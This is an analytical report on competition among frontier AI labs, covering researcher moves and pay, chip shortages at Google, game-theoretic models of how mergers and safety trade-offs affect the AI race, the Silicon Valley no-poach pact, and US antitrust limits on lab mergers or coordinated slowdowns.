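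Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his announcement, he thanked Google DeepMind and gave no reason for leaving. He planned to take time off before joining Anthropic and did not say what he would do there. Before leaving, he had moved from scientific research to Google's AI coding tools, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. He may have left because he disliked that work, or because he liked it and wanted to do it at a lab that was ahead of Google in coding.

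Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One or two important hires can attract others, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A lab may therefore pay a famous researcher more than their work alone is worth.

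### Shazeer's return to Google and second exit

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. They had wanted Google to go further with a chatbot called Meena, but the company sidetracked the project, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Financial Express' *‘Only took 10 years’*.

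In 2024 Google brought both men and other members of their team back through a licensing deal with Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion. A key purpose was to secure Shazeer's return, according to another Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. The deal also paid for the right to use Character.AI's technology. A licensing fee goes to the company, whose other shareholders can expect part of it, so the $2.7 billion was not Shazeer's salary.

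Google made Shazeer a co-leader of Gemini. The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI* describes him as a key figure in closing the gap with ChatGPT. He announced his departure on 17 June 2026, less than two years after his return. Shortly before, he had told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's computing power in favor of another project, Mint reported.

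Shazeer has not publicly said why he left. The cut is a plausible cause, though the order of events doesn't prove it. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that OpenAI put him in charge of research into model architecture, or how to build models. He made his name in this field, and testing a new architecture at scale takes a lot of computing power. But Altman also said he had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Shazeer would probably have had an attractive offer even if his team had kept its chips.

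### Competition for chips inside Google

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, but does not have enough to meet demand. Its researchers compete for them with its search business and cloud customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Those customers had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future cloud services. One of them is Anthropic, as The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* points out, so Google's researchers can lose chips to a rival lab. Google plans its allocations years ahead, but a source told CNBC that priorities can change with little notice.

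The research firm SemiAnalysis concludes in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Google Cloud won this contest and that Gemini has no chance of leading again. That forecast looks far too confident, given the coding results Google claims for Gemini 4 Neon.

Researchers also compete with one another. Andrew Dai, who used to work in Google's AI lab, said the company paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run in 2024. Some people gave up on their projects as a result. According to Dai, researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini.

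Researchers also compete for credit. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said researchers at top labs join the main language model project partly for promotion and "the glory of the big training run". Those who stay out risk having no chips to work with.

Google replied that it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs with long-term research. Several of the critics left to start companies that compete with Google for researchers, and the rejected projects may not have been good. But Sundar Pichai has acknowledged that Google doesn't have enough computing power in the near term.

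A merger of the US labs would leave this kind of rivalry in place. Researchers at Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google combined in 2023, had to outbid each other for chips, using credits from the lab in an internal market where prices changed with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation.

Suppose two labs each have 100 units of computing power, and each uses 70 for its main model and 30 for other research. After a merger, the owner could train one main model with 70 units and have 130 left for other research. It could also put 140 units into one larger model, which would leave other research with the same 60 units as before. A merger would ease the shortage only if the owner didn't spend all the savings on a bigger model.

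Competition between labs makes that choice harder. Dai wanted to improve how AI understands images but concluded he could not get enough computing power at Google. He said top labs feel they must build the best coding model because "no one wants to be second to AGI". A single owner with no close rival could more easily spare chips for a project like his.

Competition gives researchers some bargaining power. When Anna Goldie planned to leave DeepMind to start a company, Google offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million and obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered. If US labs merged, a researcher could still threaten to leave and found a startup, as Shazeer did in 2021, but could no longer threaten to join OpenAI.

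### OpenAI's average pay

Very few people receive the pay packages that make headlines, but ordinary pay at OpenAI is also high. The company gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to Xataka, a Spanish technology site. That comes to about $6 billion in total.

OpenAI's UK subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025, according to its accounts, and paid them £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million each. The shares were worth about $2 million per employee, roughly a third more than the average across OpenAI, although Xataka treats the two averages as equal.

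These averages don't describe a typical employee. Suppose ten of the 110 received £12 million each in shares. The other 100 would share £48 million, or £480,000 each, and the average would still be £1.5 million. The London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government relations, who probably earn much less than the researchers who build models.

Total pay per employee at the UK subsidiary rose by 109% from 2024, and Xataka attributes the increase to the bidding war that Meta started. Meta's offers probably explain part of it, but OpenAI's share-based pay was already rising quickly before them. Average pay can also rise when a company hires more senior people or its shares gain value.

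### Money and the other reasons to move

DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly because of aggressive recruitment by rivals and frustration at having fallen behind. They also described colleagues hurrying to join OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Google gave some staff large bonuses to stay, but employees said the bonuses did not make up for burnout. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to help Google catch up.

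Google's slow progress seems to have been more a cause of the departures than a result of them. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, and three engineers blamed Google's failure to make coding a priority. One of them said that mistake was made in the summer of 2025, almost a year before Shazeer and Jumper left. A lab that falls behind can then lose the people it needs to catch up, as leading labs become more attractive to researchers. Axios reports that many researchers expect AI to start improving itself soon and want to be at the right lab when it does.

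A researcher who accepts the smaller of two share offers may seem to be acting on principle when she is choosing the one she expects to make her richer. Suppose Google offers her $20 million in Alphabet shares over four years and Anthropic offers her $12 million in its own. If she expects Alphabet's shares to rise by 30%, Google's offer is worth $26 million to her. Anthropic's is worth more if she expects its shares to rise to at least 2.2 times their current price.

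Observer reported that Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $900 billion when Karpathy joined in May. For its shares to rise to 2.2 times their price at that valuation, investors would have to value the company at almost $2 trillion, so betting on such a rise would be optimistic.

Once a company's shares trade publicly, employees can eventually sell theirs, so money gives them less reason to stay. Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November, also gives employees other than its co-founders a separate class of shares, according to the cover of its S-1. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so they can't replace ordinary shares as pay.

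Some people left Google over its conduct. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June over an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Rene Mayrhofer, a security director for Android, wrote in his resignation letter that Google's management "has lost its moral compass". Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly given such reasons. Higher pay would probably not have kept them. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use may have made the company more appealing to people who shared these objections, but neither Jumper nor Karpathy gave that as a reason for joining.

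It is hard to estimate how much of the movement between labs is due to bidding, partly because labs offer more than money. Google offered Goldie computing power, and OpenAI offered Shazeer leadership of a research field. Pay may also seem unimportant in individual decisions because every leading lab already pays so much that a researcher with several offers can choose by the quality of the work.

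Retention rates, such as SignalFire's for Meta and Anthropic, don't show where people went or why. Competition between labs probably mattered most for Shazeer and Jumper, whom rivals hired directly from Google. It probably mattered less for Karpathy, who wanted to return to research, and Weng, who wanted to stop running a startup.

### Researchers who left for China

Chinese companies have also recruited senior researchers from US labs. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, joined TikTok's owner ByteDance in February 2025 to run its Seed model lab, according to VietTimes. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in December 2025 and took charge of all its foundation models in July 2026. Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent in mid-2026. Alibaba was expanding its recruitment of senior AI staff in North America by late November.

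Besides high pay, these companies offer computing power, research freedom and the chance to lead a team. Yao, who was born in 1998, now directs work on text, images, video and sound. A merged US lab would have fewer jobs like that because it would need only one person to lead each field. Ambitious researchers might then find Chinese offers more attractive.

Chinese recruitment doesn't appear to have caused the pay rises at US labs. OpenAI's 2025 memo about revising pay was a response to Meta. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had improved pay for some staff when Meta was making aggressive offers. Neither explanation involves ByteDance or Tencent. Employers seldom give all their reasons for a raise, so Chinese offers may have influenced some negotiations.

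Chinese companies also compete for each other's staff. Luo Fuli, who helped develop DeepSeek-V2, moved to Xiaomi in November 2025 to lead its MiMo models. When Guo Daya left DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all reportedly approached him, and he joined ByteDance in April 2026. VietTimes relays reports that his pay was among the highest in Chinese AI, though ByteDance has not confirmed a figure. All the companies involved were Chinese, so domestic competition alone can raise researchers' pay.

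## What mergers and no-poach agreements did to rivalry

No two of the five main US labs have merged, but economic models can predict the effects of a merger under stated assumptions. Precedents include a pact among technology companies to stop recruiting each other's staff, Google's combination of its two AI labs, and mergers among hard disk makers and among drug makers.

### A race with and without a merger

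Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modeled research as a race between identical firms. Each firm makes an investment that determines how soon it is likely to finish, and the first to finish wins a prize. In Lee and Wilde (1980), *Market structure and innovation*, the firms instead keep spending until one of them wins. The example below follows Lee and Wilde's version.

Each team chooses a success rate, x. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years if nobody else finishes first. The winner gets V, and running a team costs kx²/2 a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. Future money loses value at a yearly rate of r. Let V be 10, k be 10 and r be 0.1, and let a stand for the combined success rate of a team's rivals. Taking part in the race is then worth

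W = (xV − kx²/2) ÷ (r + x + a)

A team should increase x until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. The extra cost is kx. The extra gain is V − W, because winning brings in V but ends a race that was itself worth W. Setting the two equal and substituting for W gives

kx²/2 + k(r + a)x = (r + a)V

For two identical rivals, a equals x, and the equation becomes 15x² − 9x − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is about 0.70.

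A single owner of both teams pays both sets of costs and wins if either team succeeds. The race is worth (2xV − kx²) ÷ (r + 2x + a) to this owner, and the same steps give kx² + k(r + a)x = (r + a)V. With no other competitor, this becomes 10x² + x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.27, and each team works at a 61% lower rate than before the merger. The rate falls because a rival team ignores the loss it causes the other by winning first, whereas the owner of both gains nothing when one beats the other.

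If a foreign team with a fixed success rate of 0.5 also competes, the two rivals choose an effort of about 0.78 (the positive root of 15x² − 4x − 6 = 0), while the single owner chooses about 0.53 (the positive root of 10x² + 6x − 6 = 0). The merger then reduces effort by only 32%.

| Teams in the race | Rate per US team | Average wait until any team succeeds | Chance that the foreign team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
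| Two US rivals | 0.70 | 8.6 months | None |
| One US owner of both | 0.27 | 22.2 months | None |
| Two US rivals and a foreign team | 0.78 | 5.8 months | 24% |
| One US owner and a foreign team | 0.53 | 7.7 months | 32% |

The waiting times differ even more than the rates. The merger delays the first success by almost 14 months if there is no foreign team, but by less than two months if there is one. In the second case, the merger also makes the foreign team more likely to win.

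These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic. V, k and r are round numbers not based on data, and the race has a single finish line, whereas real labs release one model after another.

### How much depends on the assumptions

A real foreign lab would react to a merger. If the foreign team were identical to the US teams and chose its own rate, all three teams would choose 0.81 when competing independently. If the two US teams merged, each would drop to 0.59, and the foreign team would lower its rate slightly, to 0.77. The merger would then reduce US effort by 27%, a little less than when the foreign team's rate is fixed.

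The result also depends on when the teams pay. If each team instead paid 10x²/2 once at the start, as in Loury's version, two rivals would choose about 0.50 and a single owner 0.26. With a foreign team fixed at 0.5, the rivals would choose 0.46 and the single owner 0.35. The merger still slows the US teams, by 48% without a foreign team and 23% with one. But the foreign team now makes US rivals invest less, because it reduces their chance of recovering what they paid upfront.

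AI labs fall between the two versions. They can cut some spending if a rival pulls ahead, but Anthropic must pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing whatever happens. Economic theory alone therefore can't settle whether Chinese competition makes US labs try harder. In both versions, though, a merger slows the race, and it slows the race less when there is a foreign competitor.

Neither calculation includes any benefit from pooling researchers and chips, which could lower k, the cost of working at a given rate. In the pay-as-you-go version, if there is no foreign team, k would have to fall by 82% for the merged teams to work as fast as the two rivals did. If there is one, k would have to fall by 44%. Pooling is therefore more likely to cancel out the slowdown when a strong foreign lab is already in the race, which is one reason Forethought found the effect of a single Western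 project hard to predict.

### Safety and the decision to stop

In these calculations, a lab can choose only how fast to work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added a choice about safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team in that model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the powerful AI first, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. A higher s also makes disaster less likely, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

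Suppose, as a simple case, that two teams are competing and both know that the leader's capability is ahead by d. Let s be the leader's safety, meaning the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the "enmity" between them. To overtake the leader, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d, so winning would be worth roughly s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. It will hold back only if (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which means that s can be no higher than d ÷ e.

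If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5, its safety level can be at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe. In this model, a lab with no rivals could always be completely safe, but a real one would probably skip some precautions to earn revenue sooner.

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* states that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger of an AI disaster. One reason is that leads tend to be smaller when more teams compete. If capabilities are random and evenly spread between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the top two teams is one-seventh of that maximum with six teams and one-third with two. Merging five US labs while one Chinese lab remained would therefore more than double the leader's average margin, even if the merged lab were no more capable than an ordinary one.

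According to the same abstract, knowing more about each other's capabilities makes teams take more risks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds nearly the opposite when teams can see each other stop. In its model, two firms keep improving their technology, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leader has advanced. A firm that stops for good keeps earning from what it has already built. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 5%. If the monthly risk of disaster is 3%, the firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is 6%, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

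When firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they eventually stop advancing the technology, because each knows that if it stops at that point, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. They still advance it at least as far as one firm would if its rival had never started. The two stopping points are the same in the special case where a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm's own technology is.

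This cooperation can break down if news that one firm has stopped takes too long to reach the other, and both may then race until disaster is certain. If the news arrives fairly quickly, they do stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so both go somewhat too far. Cooperation also depends on trust, since a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. The firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but with intermediate trust they may stop at once or never. In that intermediate case, faster detection can at first make matters worse because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

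The two models reach different conclusions about information because teams learn different things in each. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams learn each other's strength before making a single, final choice, so a follower knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns what its rival has just done and still has time to respond. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed placing inside labs would help most if they quickly told other labs about a pause, but they could do harm if they mainly revealed who was ahead.

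At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A merger would remove this enforcement problem between US labs but not between the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh say their model may also apply to the rivalry between the two countries.

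*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic: in its model, rivals race however big the possible catastrophe is, provided the winner gains a large advantage. A shared catastrophe does little to deter a lab that expects to suffer it anyway if a competitor goes first. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether a lab's restraint makes its rival more cautious. If so, labs can stop without merging, but otherwise even a merger of all the US labs would be of limited use while a foreign lab kept going.

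### The hiring pact of 2005 to 2009

Employers can end competition for staff without merging by agreeing not to recruit from each other. Several of Silicon Valley's biggest companies did this in the 2000s. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010) describes five no-poach agreements among six companies. Apple had agreements with Adobe, Google and Pixar, and Google also had agreements with Intel and Intuit. The oldest began no later than May 2005.

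The companies promised not to "cold call" each other's employees, meaning to contact people who had not applied for a job. The agreement between Google and Intuit restricted only Google, while the other four restricted both companies. All five covered every employee, whatever the job or location, and had no end date. The companies did not tell their staff. Apple and Google kept lists of companies that their recruiters must not call, and Apple complained to Google about Google's recruiting in February 2006 and March 2007. Adobe agreed because it expected Apple to retaliate by competing hard for Adobe's employees if it refused.

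Senior executives enforced the pact themselves. In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, Gibson (2021) quotes an email in which Steve Jobs of Apple asked Eric Schmidt of Google to make his recruiters stop. Schmidt apologized and said the recruiter responsible would lose her job within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

A whistleblower prompted the government to investigate, and the pact began to collapse in 2009. The Justice Department sued in September 2010 and filed a proposed settlement the same day. It argued that the agreements were illegal "per se", meaning a court need not weigh any benefits against the harm. The settlement imposed no fine but banned the companies from making such agreements for five years. eBay and Lucasfilm also took part in no-poach agreements, according to Gibson. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid employees $415 million to settle a class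 action, and other companies paid $20 million.

Gibson used salaries that employees reported on the website Glassdoor to compare pay at the eight companies with pay at other technology firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. Pay at the eight was about 5% lower during the pact. The gap narrowed after 2009 and had closed by about 2012. A 2024 version of Gibson's study puts the reduction at 5.6%. Workers lost about $28,000 each over five years, or at least $3.1 billion in total, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. The companies paid back about 14% of that amount.

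The salary data start in 2007, when the pact was already running, so Gibson could compare pay during the pact only with pay afterward. His method assumes that, without the pact, salaries at the eight companies would have followed those at Amazon and the other comparison firms. If the pact also held down pay at the comparison firms, because they faced less pressure to match Google or Apple, the true effect was larger than he found.

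The 5% or 6% fall in pay is an average across more than 100,000 workers, who could still apply to the other companies themselves, so it may seem small next to Meta's offers of 2025. Share bonuses fell by about 40%, although Gibson had less complete data for them. AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares, so this figure may be a better guide to what a similar pact would do to their pay. A pact would also remove the extra pay that stars get when labs bid against each other.

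Apple and Google kept competing in other areas during their no-poach pact. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and Google's Android phones began competing with it in 2008. If OpenAI and Meta stopped recruiting from each other, they could likewise keep racing to release models. Gibson didn't measure the effect on research. A pact could slow research by keeping people from jobs where they would be more useful, or speed it up slightly by sparing teams the disruption of losing staff.

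### Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest thing to a merger of frontier labs was between two labs that Google already owned. Google started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The two remained separate for the next nine years and trained their own large language models. Google Brain helped to build PaLM, while DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. DeepMind had also spent years asking for more independence.

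On 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would combine Google Brain and DeepMind as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. The new lab pooled the two groups' researchers and backed them with Google's computing power. Its first big project was the series of models that became Gemini. Google moved more of its model-building teams into the lab in 2024.

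Sundar Pichai said that combining the teams would significantly speed up Google's progress, and releases did become more frequent. Thirteen months passed between PaLM in April 2022 and PaLM 2 in May 2023. Google then released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and versions 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3 over the next 23 months, about one every six months.

The merger probably explains only part of why Google released models more often. Google had already declared a code red over ChatGPT and was putting more people and money into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also released models more often over those years, without merging. The two PaLM releases are also a poor baseline, because Google had little reason to hurry the second until ChatGPT appeared. No one can observe what two separate labs would have released under the same pressure, but one lab with one main model probably made better use of Google's chips than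 two labs duplicating each other's work. The merger did not end the competition for chips that preceded Noam Shazeer's departure in 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Pro still missed its deadlines.

Unlike a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, combining Google's two labs removed duplication without removing a business rival, because the labs already had the same owner. OpenAI remained a competitor and was Google's main reason to hurry. The results are therefore better evidence of what a merger of US labs would do under pressure from China than of what it would do if there were no foreign labs.

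Alphabet could have ended the duplication at any time in the previous nine years, but did so only when an outside rival threatened it. In the race example, a single owner would also keep both teams, because two teams working moderately fast cost less than one working very fast. Running both is worth 7.3 to the owner, compared with 6.4 for running one. A single owner of the US labs might likewise keep several of them going.

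### Mergers among makers of hard disks and drugs

Other industries provide better evidence of what happens when real competitors merge. The number of hard disk makers fell from about a dozen in 1996 to three 20 years later, mostly because companies bought one another. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, used this history to model how companies decide each period whether to merge, innovate, enter or leave. They then simulated what would have happened under stricter or looser merger rules.

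Innovation generally increased with the number of competitors, but leveled off once there were several. Under a rule that blocked mergers when three or fewer companies remained, the industry produced an average of 48.79 innovations, according to slides from a 2019 presentation by Igami and Uetake. Allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly reduced the average by about 7%, to 45.45. The industry's most advanced technology hardly changed.

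This 7% is the effect of permitting a monopoly. A sudden merger of every company would probably have done more damage, since even under the loosest rule the simulated industry had 5.8 companies on average, compared with 6.2 under the usual rule. The looser rule also helped competition slightly, because the chance of selling out at a good price encouraged a few more companies to enter.

People in the hard disk industry gave Igami and Uetake different reasons for merging. Reggie Murray of Ministor said most mergers were meant "to kill competitors, because it's cheaper to buy them". Currie Munce of HGST said the industry had to pool its people and talent to make further breakthroughs. Both motives could exist in AI. But hard disks were nearly identical products, whereas customers still pay extra for the best AI models, which gives even a single lab some reason to keep improving.

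Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, studied the 2012 deals that reduced the number of hard disk makers from five to three. They used four measures of innovation, including research spending and patents, because any one of them can be misleading. A single measure could also be misleading for AI, since a lab can release models faster while sharing less of what it learns. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some research papers to protect its competitive position.

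The clearest evidence that a buyer may stop a competitor's research comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They compared projects bought by companies that already had a similar drug, meaning one that treated the same kind of disease in the same way, with projects bought by companies that didn't. The overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase, though the two groups had developed at about the same pace beforehand.

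Questcor, which sold the only drug of its kind for a rare type of infant seizure, bought the US rights to a competing drug, Synacthen, in 2013 and did not develop it. The study estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample, or 46 to 63 a year, eliminated a future competitor in this way.

Some overlapping projects may have ended for better reasons. The consultancy Economists Incorporated argues that a company with a similar drug may be quicker to recognize that a new one won't work. Cunningham and her colleagues considered several other innocent explanations. The pattern also appeared when the seller had only one drug, so buyers were not just picking the best project from a larger collection. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, so buyers were not mainly after the staff either.

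Economists call this motive the replacement effect, because many of the new product's sales would replace the company's own. To add it to the race example, suppose that 4 of the winner's 10 comes from customers it takes from the other US team. Two rivals now have more reason to race, because the loser is also 4 worse off, and each chooses a rate of about 0.94. A single owner gains only 6 from success and chooses 0.20. Without a foreign team, the merger would then reduce effort by 79% instead of 61%.

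However, the effect in drugs occurred mainly where the buyer had few competitors and its patent had many years left. Neither condition fits AI well, because Chinese labs sell cheap models and a frontier model can lose its lead within months. A merged US lab that shelved a better model to protect an old one would risk losing customers to DeepSeek or Moonshot, at least once their models were good enough. It might still close either the GPT or the Claude line to avoid paying for both, and users would lose some variety even if progress continued.

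### OpenAI's promise and the talks with Anthropic

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to a voluntary merger. It was concerned that the final stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

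The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI. Two labs could each think they were the more careful one, and neither would step aside. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the promise. When Google's and Anthropic's models pulled ahead in 2025 and 2026, it responded with code reds. That didn't necessarily break the promise, since a better chatbot doesn't prove that AGI is two years away, but it shows how little the promise affected ordinary competition.

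OpenAI would slow the race less by assisting the leader than by quitting. In the race example without a foreign team, two rivals take nine months on average to produce a first success. If one quits, the other slows down because it has no one left to beat, and the average wait rises to about 33 months. If the two work together as a single owner would, the wait is 22 months. But assisting would also put more safety researchers on the project that mattered most.

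OpenAI came closer to a real merger in November 2023. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. According to news reports the following week, the board asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI. Amodei declined. Ilya Sutskever, a board member at the time, later testified that he had been unhappy about the idea but that other directors were more supportive. He said Anthropic had raised practical obstacles and the discussion soon ended.

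The board probably could not have delivered the company it was offering. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned within five days. If most of the staff had left, a merger meant to combine two labs might have created a new competitor at Microsoft. The buyer of a drug company gets the drug, but much of an AI lab's value is what its researchers know, and California law generally lets them take jobs with competitors.

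A merger would also have left Google and Meta in the race. In the example, other US labs would play the same part as the foreign team, so merging two labs out of several slows the race much less than merging all of them, even if only one nation has frontier labs.

### What antitrust law allows

US law makes the largest mergers the hardest to complete. The Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and companies must tell the government about large deals before closing them. Of the high-tech mergers it reviewed between 1996 and 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) blocked none that reduced the number of competitors from five to four, a third of those that reduced it from four to three, and all that left only one or two, according to Igami and Uetake's slides.

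Under guidelines from 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. Five labs with 20% each would score 2,000. A merger of two would raise the score to 2,800, so the companies would have to rebut that presumption.

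The result depends heavily on which competitors count. Suppose the market also includes Chinese labs and other developers, and ten companies have 10% each. The score is then 1,000, and a merger of two companies raises it to only 1,200. Labs that wanted to merge would therefore have reason to emphasize Chinese competition. The government could reply that many customers won't use Chinese models, or that the labs compete for far fewer researchers than customers. It could also cite the 2026 price cuts as a benefit customers might lose.

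Courts usually weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm instead of treating it as automatically illegal, and a 1984 law extends this treatment to joint research. The Justice Department's filing in the hiring case cites computer manufacturers that formed a nonprofit venture to develop an operating system. Partners in such a project may promise not to recruit each other's staff if the project needs it. The 2010 settlement required such a promise to cover only employees expected to work on the project, identify them, and have an end date. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably include a similar clause in an agreement for a joint safety project, but could not use that project as a reason to stop recruiting from each other altogether.

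An agreement among labs to slow down is legally riskier. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research program to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation. A good motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid price competition because cheap work would endanger the public. Labs that agreed on a waiting period before using new models could argue that the wait made their products better, but they could not simply argue that competition itself is unsafe.

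The 2010 settlement still allowed each company to decide on its own not to recruit from another, as long as it didn't ask or press the other to do the same. Anthropic can likewise delay its own training without an antitrust problem, but it runs a risk if it asks OpenAI to promise the same delay. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies some protection when they carry out voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defense.
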